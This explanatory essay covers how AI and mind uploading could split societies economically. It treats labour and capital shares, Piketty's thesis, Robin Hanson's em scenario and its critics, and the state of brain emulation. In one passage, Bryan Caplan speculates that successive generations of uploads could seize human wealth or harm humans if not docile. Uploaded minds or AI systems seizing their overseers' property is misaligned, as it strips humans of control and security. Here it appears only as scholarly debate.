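# Unequal outcomes after a technological singularity: how AI and uploading could divide societies into winners and the rest

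## What the split would be and how economists measure it

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence makes technology and the economy change far faster than ever before. Some people expect it to make the world much richer, with most of the gain going to those who already own property or control the machines. In 2026 the popular name for that outcome was the "permanent underclass". *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) that first ran in the New York Times, describes the theory as it circulated in San Francisco. According to the theory, people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour entirely. After that, everyone stays in the class they are in, with the rich putting superintelligent machines to work and everyone else unemployable and living on welfare.

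Many of the people who repeat this are young, well paid and work in AI, and a good number are half joking. Chayka, writing in the New Yorker in 2025, quoted a satirical account that told its followers they had two years to start a podcast and escape. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that the phrase was a meme and a hyperbole, and doubted that most of Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. But Sun did find a weaker belief almost everywhere, that AI would widen inequality and make it harder to move up unless someone intervened.

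Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in January 2026 of an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass" that would grow as AI improved. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. By 2026, however, he thought "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long run, according to a post reproduced in Precariat Musings' *AI's permanent underclass problem*. The same page quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling the stories of AI job loss "all fake".

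City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* gives the usual argument for Andreessen's side, which is that human wants have no limit, so workers displaced by machines find other jobs, as they did after the printing press and the aeroplane. This argument has usually been right so far, but it assumes that the new jobs will go to people rather than to more machines, which is the point in dispute.

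Most economists do not expect a permanent underclass. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their forecasts for American growth stayed close to the historical trend. They cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and shortages of energy and chips. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last reached in 1939. The economists may not have taken this scenario seriously enough,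 since they also expected an economy with such robots to grow by only 3.5% a year.

Economists' opinions have been changing. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes how the economist Alex Imas, once a sceptic, changed his mind in late 2024 when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers, said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or severely concentrates wealth "is not predetermined", and the signatories did not predict an underclass. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about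 jobs in June 2026. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

### Poverty, relative gaps and power

People who argue about the underclass often mean different things by "left behind." It can mean being poor, being much less rich than others, or having no say.

Poverty is the simplest of these. A person is poor in the absolute sense when their income does not cover necessities such as food and housing, regardless of what others have. Economists call the lowest wage on which a worker can survive the subsistence wage. In the worst scenarios, competition from machines pushes human pay below it.

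A relative gap can widen while everyone gets richer. Scott Alexander uses this point to mock the "permanent underclass" meme in his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He jokes that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, the worst that can happen to the reader in a future where a few AI magnates own galaxies is to own a terraformed moon in one of them. Alexander is mocking well-off engineers who worry about their rank. His point is much weaker against people who expect the magnates to share nothing.

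Economists usually measure the relative gap with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has all the income. If five people earn $20,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $90,000 a year, their average income is $40,000. The average difference in income across the ten possible pairs of people is $32,000. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average income, which gives 0.4. The American figure for income before redistribution is similar, at 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

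Now suppose a boom doubles the first four incomes and multiplies the fifth by ten. The poorest have twice what they had, yet the coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.79. People who agree on all these figures will still disagree about whether the boom was good if some care about reducing poverty and others about equality.

The Gini coefficient does not measure power. Sun reports Amodei's worry that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that fully replacing workers would remove that leverage. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten described what this would mean for someone living comfortably on a state payment. Workers today can refuse an offer that is too low. Once nobody needs their work, their income depends entirely on politics and law, and nothing stops a later government from halving the payment for people whose opinions it dislikes. Someone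 in that position would not be poor and might even live in a fairly equal country.

Another Astral Codex Ten reader questioned whether any of these gaps would be permanent. The reader argued that citizens can vote themselves a share of the new wealth if the present political order survives, and that if it doesn't, nobody has an obvious reason to keep respecting the property rights of the rich. A lasting split would therefore require the law to protect fortunes, and voters to leave them alone, for generations. Others replied that voters do not take such a share now, and that for most of recorded history the upper class has shared only when forced to. Still, the dilemma shows that the meme depends on politics far more than its talk of machines suggests.

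The people at the top could fall too. In *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (roughly, "A frightening idea is going round Silicon Valley"), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 格隆 (2026) compares today's elites to the European aristocrats who lost their position around the First World War. 格隆 argues that modern elites depend on privileged information, control of distribution and the size of their organisations, and that AI is weakening all three at once. The warning is fair for software executives but applies less to people who own the chips.

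### Labour, capital and what each one earns

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists now use the phrase routinely, and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) titled their National Bureau of Economic Research volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Full automation goes further and means that machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones, without human labour. The economist Philip Trammell adds in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that people might still work in such a world, and might even earn very high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. An upload is a working computer copy of a particular human mind, which the economist Robin Hanson later called an "em". Uploads are hard to fit into economists' categories because they do the work of a person but their owners can copy them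 like software.

Economists divide all income between labour and capital. In a barber's shop, the barber's hours are labour, and the chair and scissors are capital. Apart from people's labour, everything productive that can be owned is capital, including machines, chips, buildings and company shares. The fraction of income that goes to workers is the labour share. The rest goes to owners and is the capital share, which has historically ranged from 20 to 40% in developed countries. Much of the forecasting about AI is about how income will be split between the two. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an American labour share of 60%, somewhat below its older level. In the paper's extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls to 45%.

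The split matters because labour is spread much more evenly than capital. Everyone has one brain and 24 hours a day. Pay differs enormously, but nobody can work a thousand shifts at once or, slavery aside, buy other people's working lives and leave them to their children. Capital has no such limit, because owners can use the income from one building to buy another, and their heirs can keep doing the same. Trammell notes that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record, and the American Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.75.

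Concentrated ownership adds little to income inequality, though, if the thing owned earns only a small share of total income. In Trammell's example, two firms grow most of America's carrots, and this adds almost nothing to inequality. The same would be true of capital as a whole if its share of income were tiny. People who expect a split predict that capital income, which is very concentrated, will grow until it makes up nearly all income.

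AI could therefore make workers more equal to one another while making society less equal. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% overall, and by around 30% among the less experienced and less skilled. If pay follows productivity, the pay gap between novices and veterans narrows. But Leigh also expects automation to raise the return to wealth, and warns that the few owners of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, could collect a toll from the whole economy.

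### Hammers, hands and robots

Whether workers gain or lose when there is more capital depends on how easily capital can replace them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Hammers and carpenters' labor are complements. A carpenter's first hammer helps a great deal, a spare helps a little, and a third goes unused because the carpenter has only two hands. As hammers become more plentiful, each one earns its owner less, and labor, now scarcer relative to hammers, earns more. A robot that can do everything a carpenter does is a substitute for that labor. The thousandth robot is about as useful as the first because it doesn't need a worker to use it.

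When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements, and accumulating capital reduces the share of income that goes to its owners. An owner who buys another hammer still gains, but at the expense of other hammer owners. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and accumulation raises the owners' share. At exactly 1, the shares don't change.

### Piketty's thesis and the case against it

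The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock resets it. The rich save more of what they earn, and large fortunes earn higher returns because their owners can pay for better managers. The return on capital, meaning the yearly income from capital as a percentage of its value, also tends to exceed the growth rate of the economy. A fortune that earns 5% a year, all of it reinvested, doubles in about 14 years, while wages growing by 2% a year take 35. The standard objection is that accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, because each additional machine or tool earns less and makes workers more valuable. Piketty's argument requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes, but most of the evidence suggests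 they have been complements in the past.

The share of income that goes to capital owners depends on how far the return falls as capital accumulates. Suppose a country's capital is worth five years of its income and returns 5% a year, so its owners receive a quarter of all income. If they save until the capital is worth ten years of income, they receive half of all income at a 5% return, a quarter at 2.5%, and a fifth at 2%, which is less than before they started saving. Piketty could point to a long record in which the return stayed between 4 and 5%. Equitable Growth's *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie* notes that he left open whether this was because machines replace workers easily or because the powerful, or custom, kept the return up.

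Several kinds of evidence suggest that capital does not readily replace labour. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that reached this conclusion, at least for the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors mostly work on saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And if machines could already multiply output without more workers, growth should have sped up with each advance in technology, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

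Matthew Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, argued that Piketty had assumed too high an elasticity. Owners keep only what is left after replacing worn-out machines, and once Rognlie allowed for this, the usual estimates of the elasticity came out well below Piketty's assumption. Rognlie (2016) found that housing accounted for all of the long rise in capital's share in large developed countries. More expensive housing does increase inequality, but it is poor evidence that machines can replace workers.

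A famous 2014 poll is weaker evidence against Thomas Piketty than people took it to be. The University of Chicago asked leading economists whether the gap between the return on capital and growth was the most powerful force behind the rise in American wealth inequality since the 1970s. According to Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"*, 59% disagreed, 21% strongly disagreed and 18% were uncertain. But Piketty had not made that claim. He blamed the rising incomes of the very rich for the increase in those decades and used the gap for his forecast. He would probably have voted with the majority, as the economist Justin Wolfers pointed out in remarks quoted in the Ford School's *Mainstream economists express skepticism about Piketty*.

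A few of the economists polled looked ahead unprompted. In their comments in the Kent Clark Center's *Piketty on Inequality*, Angus Deaton wrote "maybe in the future", and Emmanuel Saez expected the gap to be central "down the road". Neither mentioned AI, but Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel do in their essay. They accept that the objection held in the past but argue that it fails once tools no longer need people to use them.

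## Robin Hanson's scenario of uploaded minds that can be copied

Robin Hanson's essay "If Uploads Come First", published in the magazine Extropy in 1994, describes an economy in which factories could make workers. Hanson assumed that writing human-level AI from scratch would stay too hard for a long time, and that engineers would copy the brain instead. They would take a brain apart, record each small unit along with its state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Some people doubt that such a model would feel anything, but Hanson's economic argument only requires that it behave as the original person would.

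### How copying brings wages down

A human lawyer takes about 25 years to raise and train, while a copy of an uploaded lawyer starts work at once, knowing everything the original knew when the copy was made.

Hanson's example is an upload who drafts contracts for a living. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start with nothing. The original agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends mostly on what the copy can earn. If wages are high enough, the copy can start without a gift by borrowing the money for her computer and body and repaying it out of her wages.

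Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year. A copy of an uploaded lawyer is willing to live on $20,000, including electricity and repairs, and the payments on her hardware come to another $20,000. At any wage above $40,000, both she and the lender gain from making one more copy. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls until it reaches $40,000. If a rival upload is willing to live on $10,000, her copies push the wage down to $30,000 and take over the market. Cheaper hardware lowers the wage further. There are now more contract lawyers than ever, many of them copies of the same woman, but human lawyers with families to support leave the profession long before the wage falls this far.

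Wages would collapse even if most uploads refused to be copied. In Hanson's scenario, a few willing uploads would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep pay high. Other professions would follow, because a lender could also finance a copy's training and then sell the trained worker many times over, much as a company sells software. A family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its price up, so pay wouldn't necessarily fall to the minimum everywhere at once. Physical jobs would last longer while uploads lacked good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

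Human populations have escaped subsistence living for the last few centuries because wealth has grown faster than population. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build the hardware and lenders would finance it.

Few people today would agree to be copied into a life of hard work at the lowest possible pay. Hanson argued that this reluctance wouldn't matter for long, because those who accepted would multiply and soon make up most of the population. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually low demands, who are the most likely to repay a loan. A copy also inherits its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits a parent's. Hanson expected uploads to keep the comforts that made them productive and give up the rest. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, since a family that copied itself recklessly would run out of money.

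All this depends on the loans. Courts would have to make copies repay debts that someone agreed to before the copies existed, and lenders would need some protection against copies that refuse to repay. Hanson suggested that lenders deny credit to any family that includes a deliberate defaulter. A country that banned such loans would still get copies, but only as many as uploads and their backers could pay for without borrowing.

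### Who gains and who loses

The biggest winners could be the first few dozen people uploaded. Hanson thought that billions of their copies might fill almost every job. This could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if computers were cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast, giving them years of experience before anyone else was uploaded. Someone just as able who was uploaded a little later might find no work. The first uploads would win in the sense of having many copies, but most of those copies would be poor.

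Hanson concluded that delaying uploading would increase inequality, so he wanted faster research. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads could multiply and speed up immediately, leaving latecomers even less chance to compete. But this argument applies only to competition among people who hope to be uploaded. A delay would help people who own nothing by giving them time to acquire something. A government strong enough to enforce a delay could perhaps also require that thousands of people be scanned before anyone could make copies.

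In Hanson's scenario, people who are not uploaded lose their wages and live on what they own. If they own shares in the firms that lend to uploads, they collect part of every copy's pay. A person with diversified investments "could stop working, yet get richer and richer", Hanson wrote. He argued that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise. But in his example, everyone holds roughly the same mix of assets, including earning power. In reality, people's assets differ widely. A young worker's wealth, for example, is nearly all future wages, which uploads would destroy.

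Hanson proposed letting people whose only asset is their labour sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. They would have to sell early, because once investors expect uploads, nobody will pay much for a claim on a human's wages. He also predicted that many people who could diversify wouldn't, and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

In that case, Hanson thought, politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban uploading. He noted in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would be a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich. For example, a displaced lawyer who owns her house would be much better off than the copy who took her job. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise because sharply segregated classes tend to rebel, so the tax could fund only limited compensation.

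Hanson denied that the copies would be worse off by their own standards. He argued that they would prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. This argument is reasonable for an upload who chooses to copy herself, but it is less convincing after lenders have selected the people who complain least over many generations of copying.

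### What *The Age of Em* made more precise

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which he summarised in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). In his scenario, all humans must quickly retire, though as a group they are rich and getting richer. Most uploads are copies of the best few hundred humans, and they typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many exist for only a few hours, to do one task. The whole era may last a year or two by the human calendar, which is a thousand years or more for a typical upload. Hanson would not guess what comes next.

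Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex describes how far employers could take the copying of uploaded minds. A hospital could save an uploaded surgeon's state after a good night's sleep and start a copy from it. When the copy tired, the hospital would delete it and start another, getting as many working days as it liked from one night's sleep.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* asked whether "near subsistence" meant wages 50% above the minimum or 1%. A reply under the review, evidently from Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. The reviewer also doubted that such uploads were really poor, since one could equally call them rich people with high living expenses. An upload's main expense is renting a computer, and even a virtual penthouse costs almost nothing.

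The book also assumes that the economy doubles every month. An investment of $1,000 that kept pace would be worth about $4 million after a year, while someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. This makes the split among humans much sharper than in the essay. Even a small holding becomes a fortune if its owner can survive until it grows and nobody takes it away, so Hanson wanted everyone to have assets or insurance beforehand. He did not expect ownership to spread on its own. Replying to a review by Steve Fuller, he said he expected capital's share of income to stay high and its ownership to stay very unequal.

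In *Em Redistribution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that if nearly all uploads earn close to subsistence, their individual wages will be more equal than wages are today. The Gini coefficient for upload wages could therefore be low. But clans, his word for all the copies of one person, would differ enormously in size. One might have billions of members and another only three. Governments don't tax large families to help small ones, and Hanson saw little reason for them to start doing so with clans.

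An ordinary welfare state covering both humans and uploads would transfer money from humans to uploads, who earn less. Humans who made only a few copies would tend to give them comfortable incomes, so those copies would pay too. The money would go to the huge, poor clans of the most successful humans. Perversely, the descendants of less successful people would therefore subsidize the descendants of more successful ones.

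### Fortunes that never die

Some uploads would save, so inequality among them would depend on more than wages. In *Future Wealth Inequity*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used a number called the tail exponent to estimate how unequal their savings might become.

The tail exponent measures how quickly the number of people falls as wealth rises. With an exponent of 1, a tenth as many people have ten times as much wealth, so if 1,000 people have more than $1 billion, 100 have more than $10 billion. With an exponent of 1.4, only about 40 do. A lower exponent means more very large fortunes. Hanson put the exponent at about 1.4 for individual wealth and about 1 for the sizes of firms and cities.

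The exponent determines the richest person's share of all wealth. If seven billion people are ranked by wealth and the exponent is 1, the second richest has half as much as the richest, the third has a third as much, and so on. All the fortunes together come to about 23 times the largest one, so the richest person holds about 4% of everything. If the exponent is 1.4, the total is roughly 2,300 times the largest fortune, and the richest person holds about 0.04%. In Hanson's figures, the top fortune would rise from $75 billion to $7.5 trillion in a world worth $200 trillion.

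Hanson expected the exponent to fall because uploads could live as long as they could pay for it. Human fortunes tend to break up because people die after similar lifespans, spend more as they get richer, and leave their money to heirs with different habits. Firms and cities can last much longer. A frugal upload could too, reinvesting for centuries of subjective time with the same temperament.

More uploads would make wealth more concentrated, although the richest individual would hold a slightly smaller share. With an exponent of 1 and a population of seven billion, the richest 63,000 own half of all wealth. With a population of a trillion, the richest individual's share falls to about 3.5%, but the richest 750,000 own half of all wealth, and they are a much smaller fraction of the population.

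The estimate is only as reliable as the comparison between uploads and firms, and is very sensitive to it. If the exponent fell only to 1.2, the richest would hold about 0.4%, a tenth of Hanson's figure. A fortune would also have to survive taxes, thefts and revolutions over what its owner would experience as centuries.

### Slaves, rebels or retirees

Hanson's colleague and fellow economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had made a very good future for humans sound grim. In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objected to Hanson calling people "marginalized" when they own most of the world and no longer have to work. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, he asked whether anyone feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars. Hanson replied that he used the word because many people mind losing their place at the centre of things,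 even when they understand they would be rich.

Hanson and Caplan were both talking about humans as a group. Even if retired humans together owned nearly everything, many of them could still own nothing, and Caplan's point about shareholders would not apply to people without shares.

Caplan's larger disagreement was about what kind of people the uploads would be. He argued that employers who can copy anyone will choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and will own the copies. Most humans wouldn't regard uploads as human, and they wouldn't be legally human either. Owners could then motivate uploads with pain, as Stalin motivated his nuclear scientists with the threat of execution, whereas free workers would quit if threatened.

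Hanson answered that slavery had been the exception in history and that pain seems to help only with routine physical work. He said the best evidence about productive uploads is the most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work out of them by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be killed against their will. This is a good reply about the first uploads, but it doesn't show that stolen copies, or copies made a thousand generations later, would be treated well. Hanson had worried in 1994 about pirates running millions of stolen copies as slaves. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen called some statements in Hanson's summary of the literature on slavery simply wrong.

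The two tried to settle the matter by having Caplan check five random pages of the book. Caplan declared it 80% wrong. Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, counted 63% wrong from the same remarks and attributed about half of that to Caplan's belief that uploads would be literally robot-like. Caplan also held that uploads would own nothing and humans would keep 100% of the wealth, while Hanson expected the human share to fall slowly.

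Slavery would matter a great deal to the uploads, but it would have less effect on the division among humans. An owner who takes everything a slave produces beyond its upkeep does only slightly better than an employer who pays a free upload 10% above subsistence, so in both cases only the humans with capital gain.

Caplan then used Hanson's timescale to challenge his hope that uploads would respect human property. Hanson had compared uploads to workers today, who don't rob retirees because everyone relies on the same laws and banks. Caplan supposed that each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth. Since about 100 upload generations pass in one human year, the yearly risk would be around 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan asked whether the calculation was wrong, and if so, why.

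The 0.5% figure is invented, and the risk needn't be the same in every generation. If human property survived the first fifty generations, the fifty-first might well leave it alone too. But Caplan is right that humans would have to trust institutions that age a thousand years for every year humans do. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concluded that humans would stay in charge if uploads were docile, and that uploads would probably do terrible things to humans if they weren't. By that reasoning, people hoping to retire on their investments would be safer if uploads were less human than Hanson expects.

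Caplan also called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim", because zoning, scarce resources and regulation would get in the way. He would have been amazed if uploads even doubled the growth rate. Hanson pointed out that growth had already sped up more than fiftyfold twice, with farming and then with industry. Caplan has the stronger argument, at least about monthly doubling, since every further acceleration runs into new obstacles. Slower growth would not protect wages, however, because copies could still undercut humans in an economy growing at 5% a year. At that rate, a human with $1,000 in the bank would no longer become a millionaire as wages fell.

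### Alexander's fear about the workers

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but disliked the outcome. He described the humans as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy", absurdly rich and irrelevant. He worried more about what competition would do to the uploads. An employer who can edit a mind could give it the focus that a stimulant provides without the side effects, remove its interest in sex, and control its sense of reward, producing a worker who never wants to think about anything except the task. Alexander saw little difference between a world full of such workers and one in which algorithms trade with other algorithms and nobody benefits.

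In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replied that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive. He argued that breaks improve work, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who attend only to the task lose out to those who build relationships. As evidence, he cited Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays and whom people in an upload economy would want to copy more or less as he is.

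This is persuasive for surgeons and managers, but much less so for an upload that exists for two hours to check one contract. A commenter on the post noted that a modified upload doing the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so finding such changes would be very profitable. Hanson limited his claim to the early years of the era and gave no long-term assurances.

### How near brain emulation is

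Hanson's scenario needs copies of particular people, including their skills. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish such copies from good imitations. A language model trained on someone's diary can reproduce their style, but it will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

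Nobody is close to uploading a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit-fly brains, but no one has simultaneously recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan.

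The most famous upload so far is a fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form memories. An upload that can't learn would be useless in almost any job. After a larger map came out later in the year, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies", explaining that a wiring diagram shows how many connections there are between neurons but not their exact strength and timing.

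Schons's optimistic dates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) are three to eight years for an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain, the 2030s for a mouse brain at a cost of about $1 billion, and the late 2040s for a human brain at a cost of tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data. They would lack an individual's training, such as a law degree, so the first step of Hanson's argument would fail until someone could copy a particular person.

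Early copies would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Even at $10,000 a chip, 20,000 chips would cost $200 million, more than a copy working as a contract lawyer could repay if it borrowed the money. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such minds. Wages would not collapse until hardware became far cheaper.

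### If other AI comes first

Hanson thought uploads would probably come first. He had asked AI experts how far their fields had advanced in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, which suggested that human-level AI was centuries off. Uploads looked feasible in about a century. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within fifty years, but relied on a few enthusiasts to estimate when uploading would arrive. Engineers also rarely succeed by copying biology in detail; cars don't use artificial muscles and aeroplanes don't flap their wings.

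In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that brains are so much better integrated than ordinary software that uploads would take back mental work people had already lost to computers. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event. By then it looked very unlikely that uploads would arrive before AI with general human abilities. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects such AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before the first human upload. Even with the AI's help, it says, uploading would take at least another six months and more likely over a year. Uploads would then arrive in an economy where machines already did the work, and nobody would lend to them against their wages. Uploading might survive mainly as something the rich buy to live longer.

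Trained AI systems can also be copied. Each copy can start work at once with all the original's skills, and an investor can pay for another copy out of what it earns. Competition between copies should push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them. Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice to diversify was the same if AI came first. It is less clear whether human wages would fall as far with AI as with uploads. He told MIT IDE that uploads would compete with people at almost everything because they are so similar to people, whereas very different machines might leave some jobs that humans do better.

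AI would also change who gets the money. Ordinary software has no lowest acceptable wage, so nobody would have to search for people willing to live on little, and copies of a few dozen lucky people would not fill the labour market. Taxing the machines would no longer mean taxing the poor, unless the machines had interests that counted. An upload keeps a small part of what it earns and may save it for a thousand years, but everything software produces beyond its running costs goes to its owner, its customers or the state.

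## How much income would go to owners under full automation

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and Patel published on 29 December 2025, argues that under full automation nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

They accept that when the rich saved more in the past, returns fell and wages rose, which limited the owners' share of income. But they argue that this stops once machines can run, repair and build other machines. Saving then adds robots that are nearly as useful as the existing ones, so the owners' share rises towards 100%.

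Trammell and Patel compare the old pattern to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners all dig new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less in total.

Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on full automation. If people stay necessary for some important goods, the services of even very powerful AI could become cheap, and people would spend more of their budgets on what only humans can provide. Labour's share of income could then rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect, which is also why haircuts have become more expensive relative to televisions.

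In January 2026, Trammell and Patel clarified their definition of full automation. Machines don't have to take every job, but each job needs a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't move most of their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. This makes the definition easier to meet, but it also relies on an assumption about customers' tastes. Trammell and Patel gave no date of their own. They cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted before the rapid progress of 2026, whose median estimate for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100.

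### Evidence from economies that still need workers

The historical record supports the first half of the argument. Besides citing the review of 2,419 estimates, Trammell and Patel point out that the capital share stayed roughly constant for centuries. We would expect this if production needs both workers and machines, just as people's spending on left shoes keeps pace with their spending on right shoes, but it would be a strange coincidence if owners could replace workers with machines.

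They argue that if a firm has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same job, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Inventors would then concentrate on the robots instead of on saving labour.

Piketty's main evidence that capital can replace labour came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to their income than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised the owners' share of income, but the share fell. Trammell and Patel suggest that the wars had destroyed so much equipment that workers could have used far more than they had, so owners could rebuild for some time without lowering their return. They also note that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. If they are right, a few decades in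 which capital accumulates and its share holds up don't prove that machines can replace people.

The same caution applies to recent American figures. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income in American business outside farming has risen to as much as 44%. In a June 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Alex Imas, who then directed research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said that accounting changes might explain the shift. He cited work that found no fall in labour's share once the accounting is consistent.

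In the same discussion, Trammell said that in one sense nobody has fully automated anything yet. A computer factory may have few workers, but people still build its machines and supply the parts for them. Economists who trace the whole supply chain of American computers and electronics find that about half of the income goes to capital, and this share has been very stable.

So all 2,419 estimates come from economies in which machines still need people for some of the work. They are good evidence that Piketty was wrong about the past, but we can learn little from them about robots that can build robots. Trammell and Patel have no data for the second half of their argument either. They reason from what such a robot would be, and even their critics mostly accept that it would make capital a much better substitute for labour.

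### The capital share in figures

Economists often describe production with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution stays the same however much capital there is. If K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Y total output, then:

Y = [aKⁿ + (1 − a)Lⁿ]¹ᐟⁿ

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily capital counts. The exponent *n* equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity, so *n* is ½ when σ is 2 and −1 when σ is 0.5.

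In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns the extra output it makes possible, which works out here as aKⁿ⁻¹Y¹⁻ⁿ. Multiplying this by K gives the total income of all owners, and dividing by Y gives their share:

capital share = aKⁿ / [aKⁿ + (1 − a)Lⁿ]

Capital and labour affect the owners' share of income only through their ratio. Let *k* be capital per worker and *a* be 1/3, so that owners receive a third of all income when *k* is 1. Their share is then kⁿ/(kⁿ + 2).

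Suppose capital per worker rises 100-fold. With an elasticity of 2, kⁿ is the square root of 100, which is 10, so the owners' share is 10/12, or about 83%. With an elasticity of 0.5, kⁿ is 1/100, so their share is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%.

| Capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 1 | Capital share, elasticity 2 | Yearly return, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
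| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 11% | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 33% | 98% | 11% |

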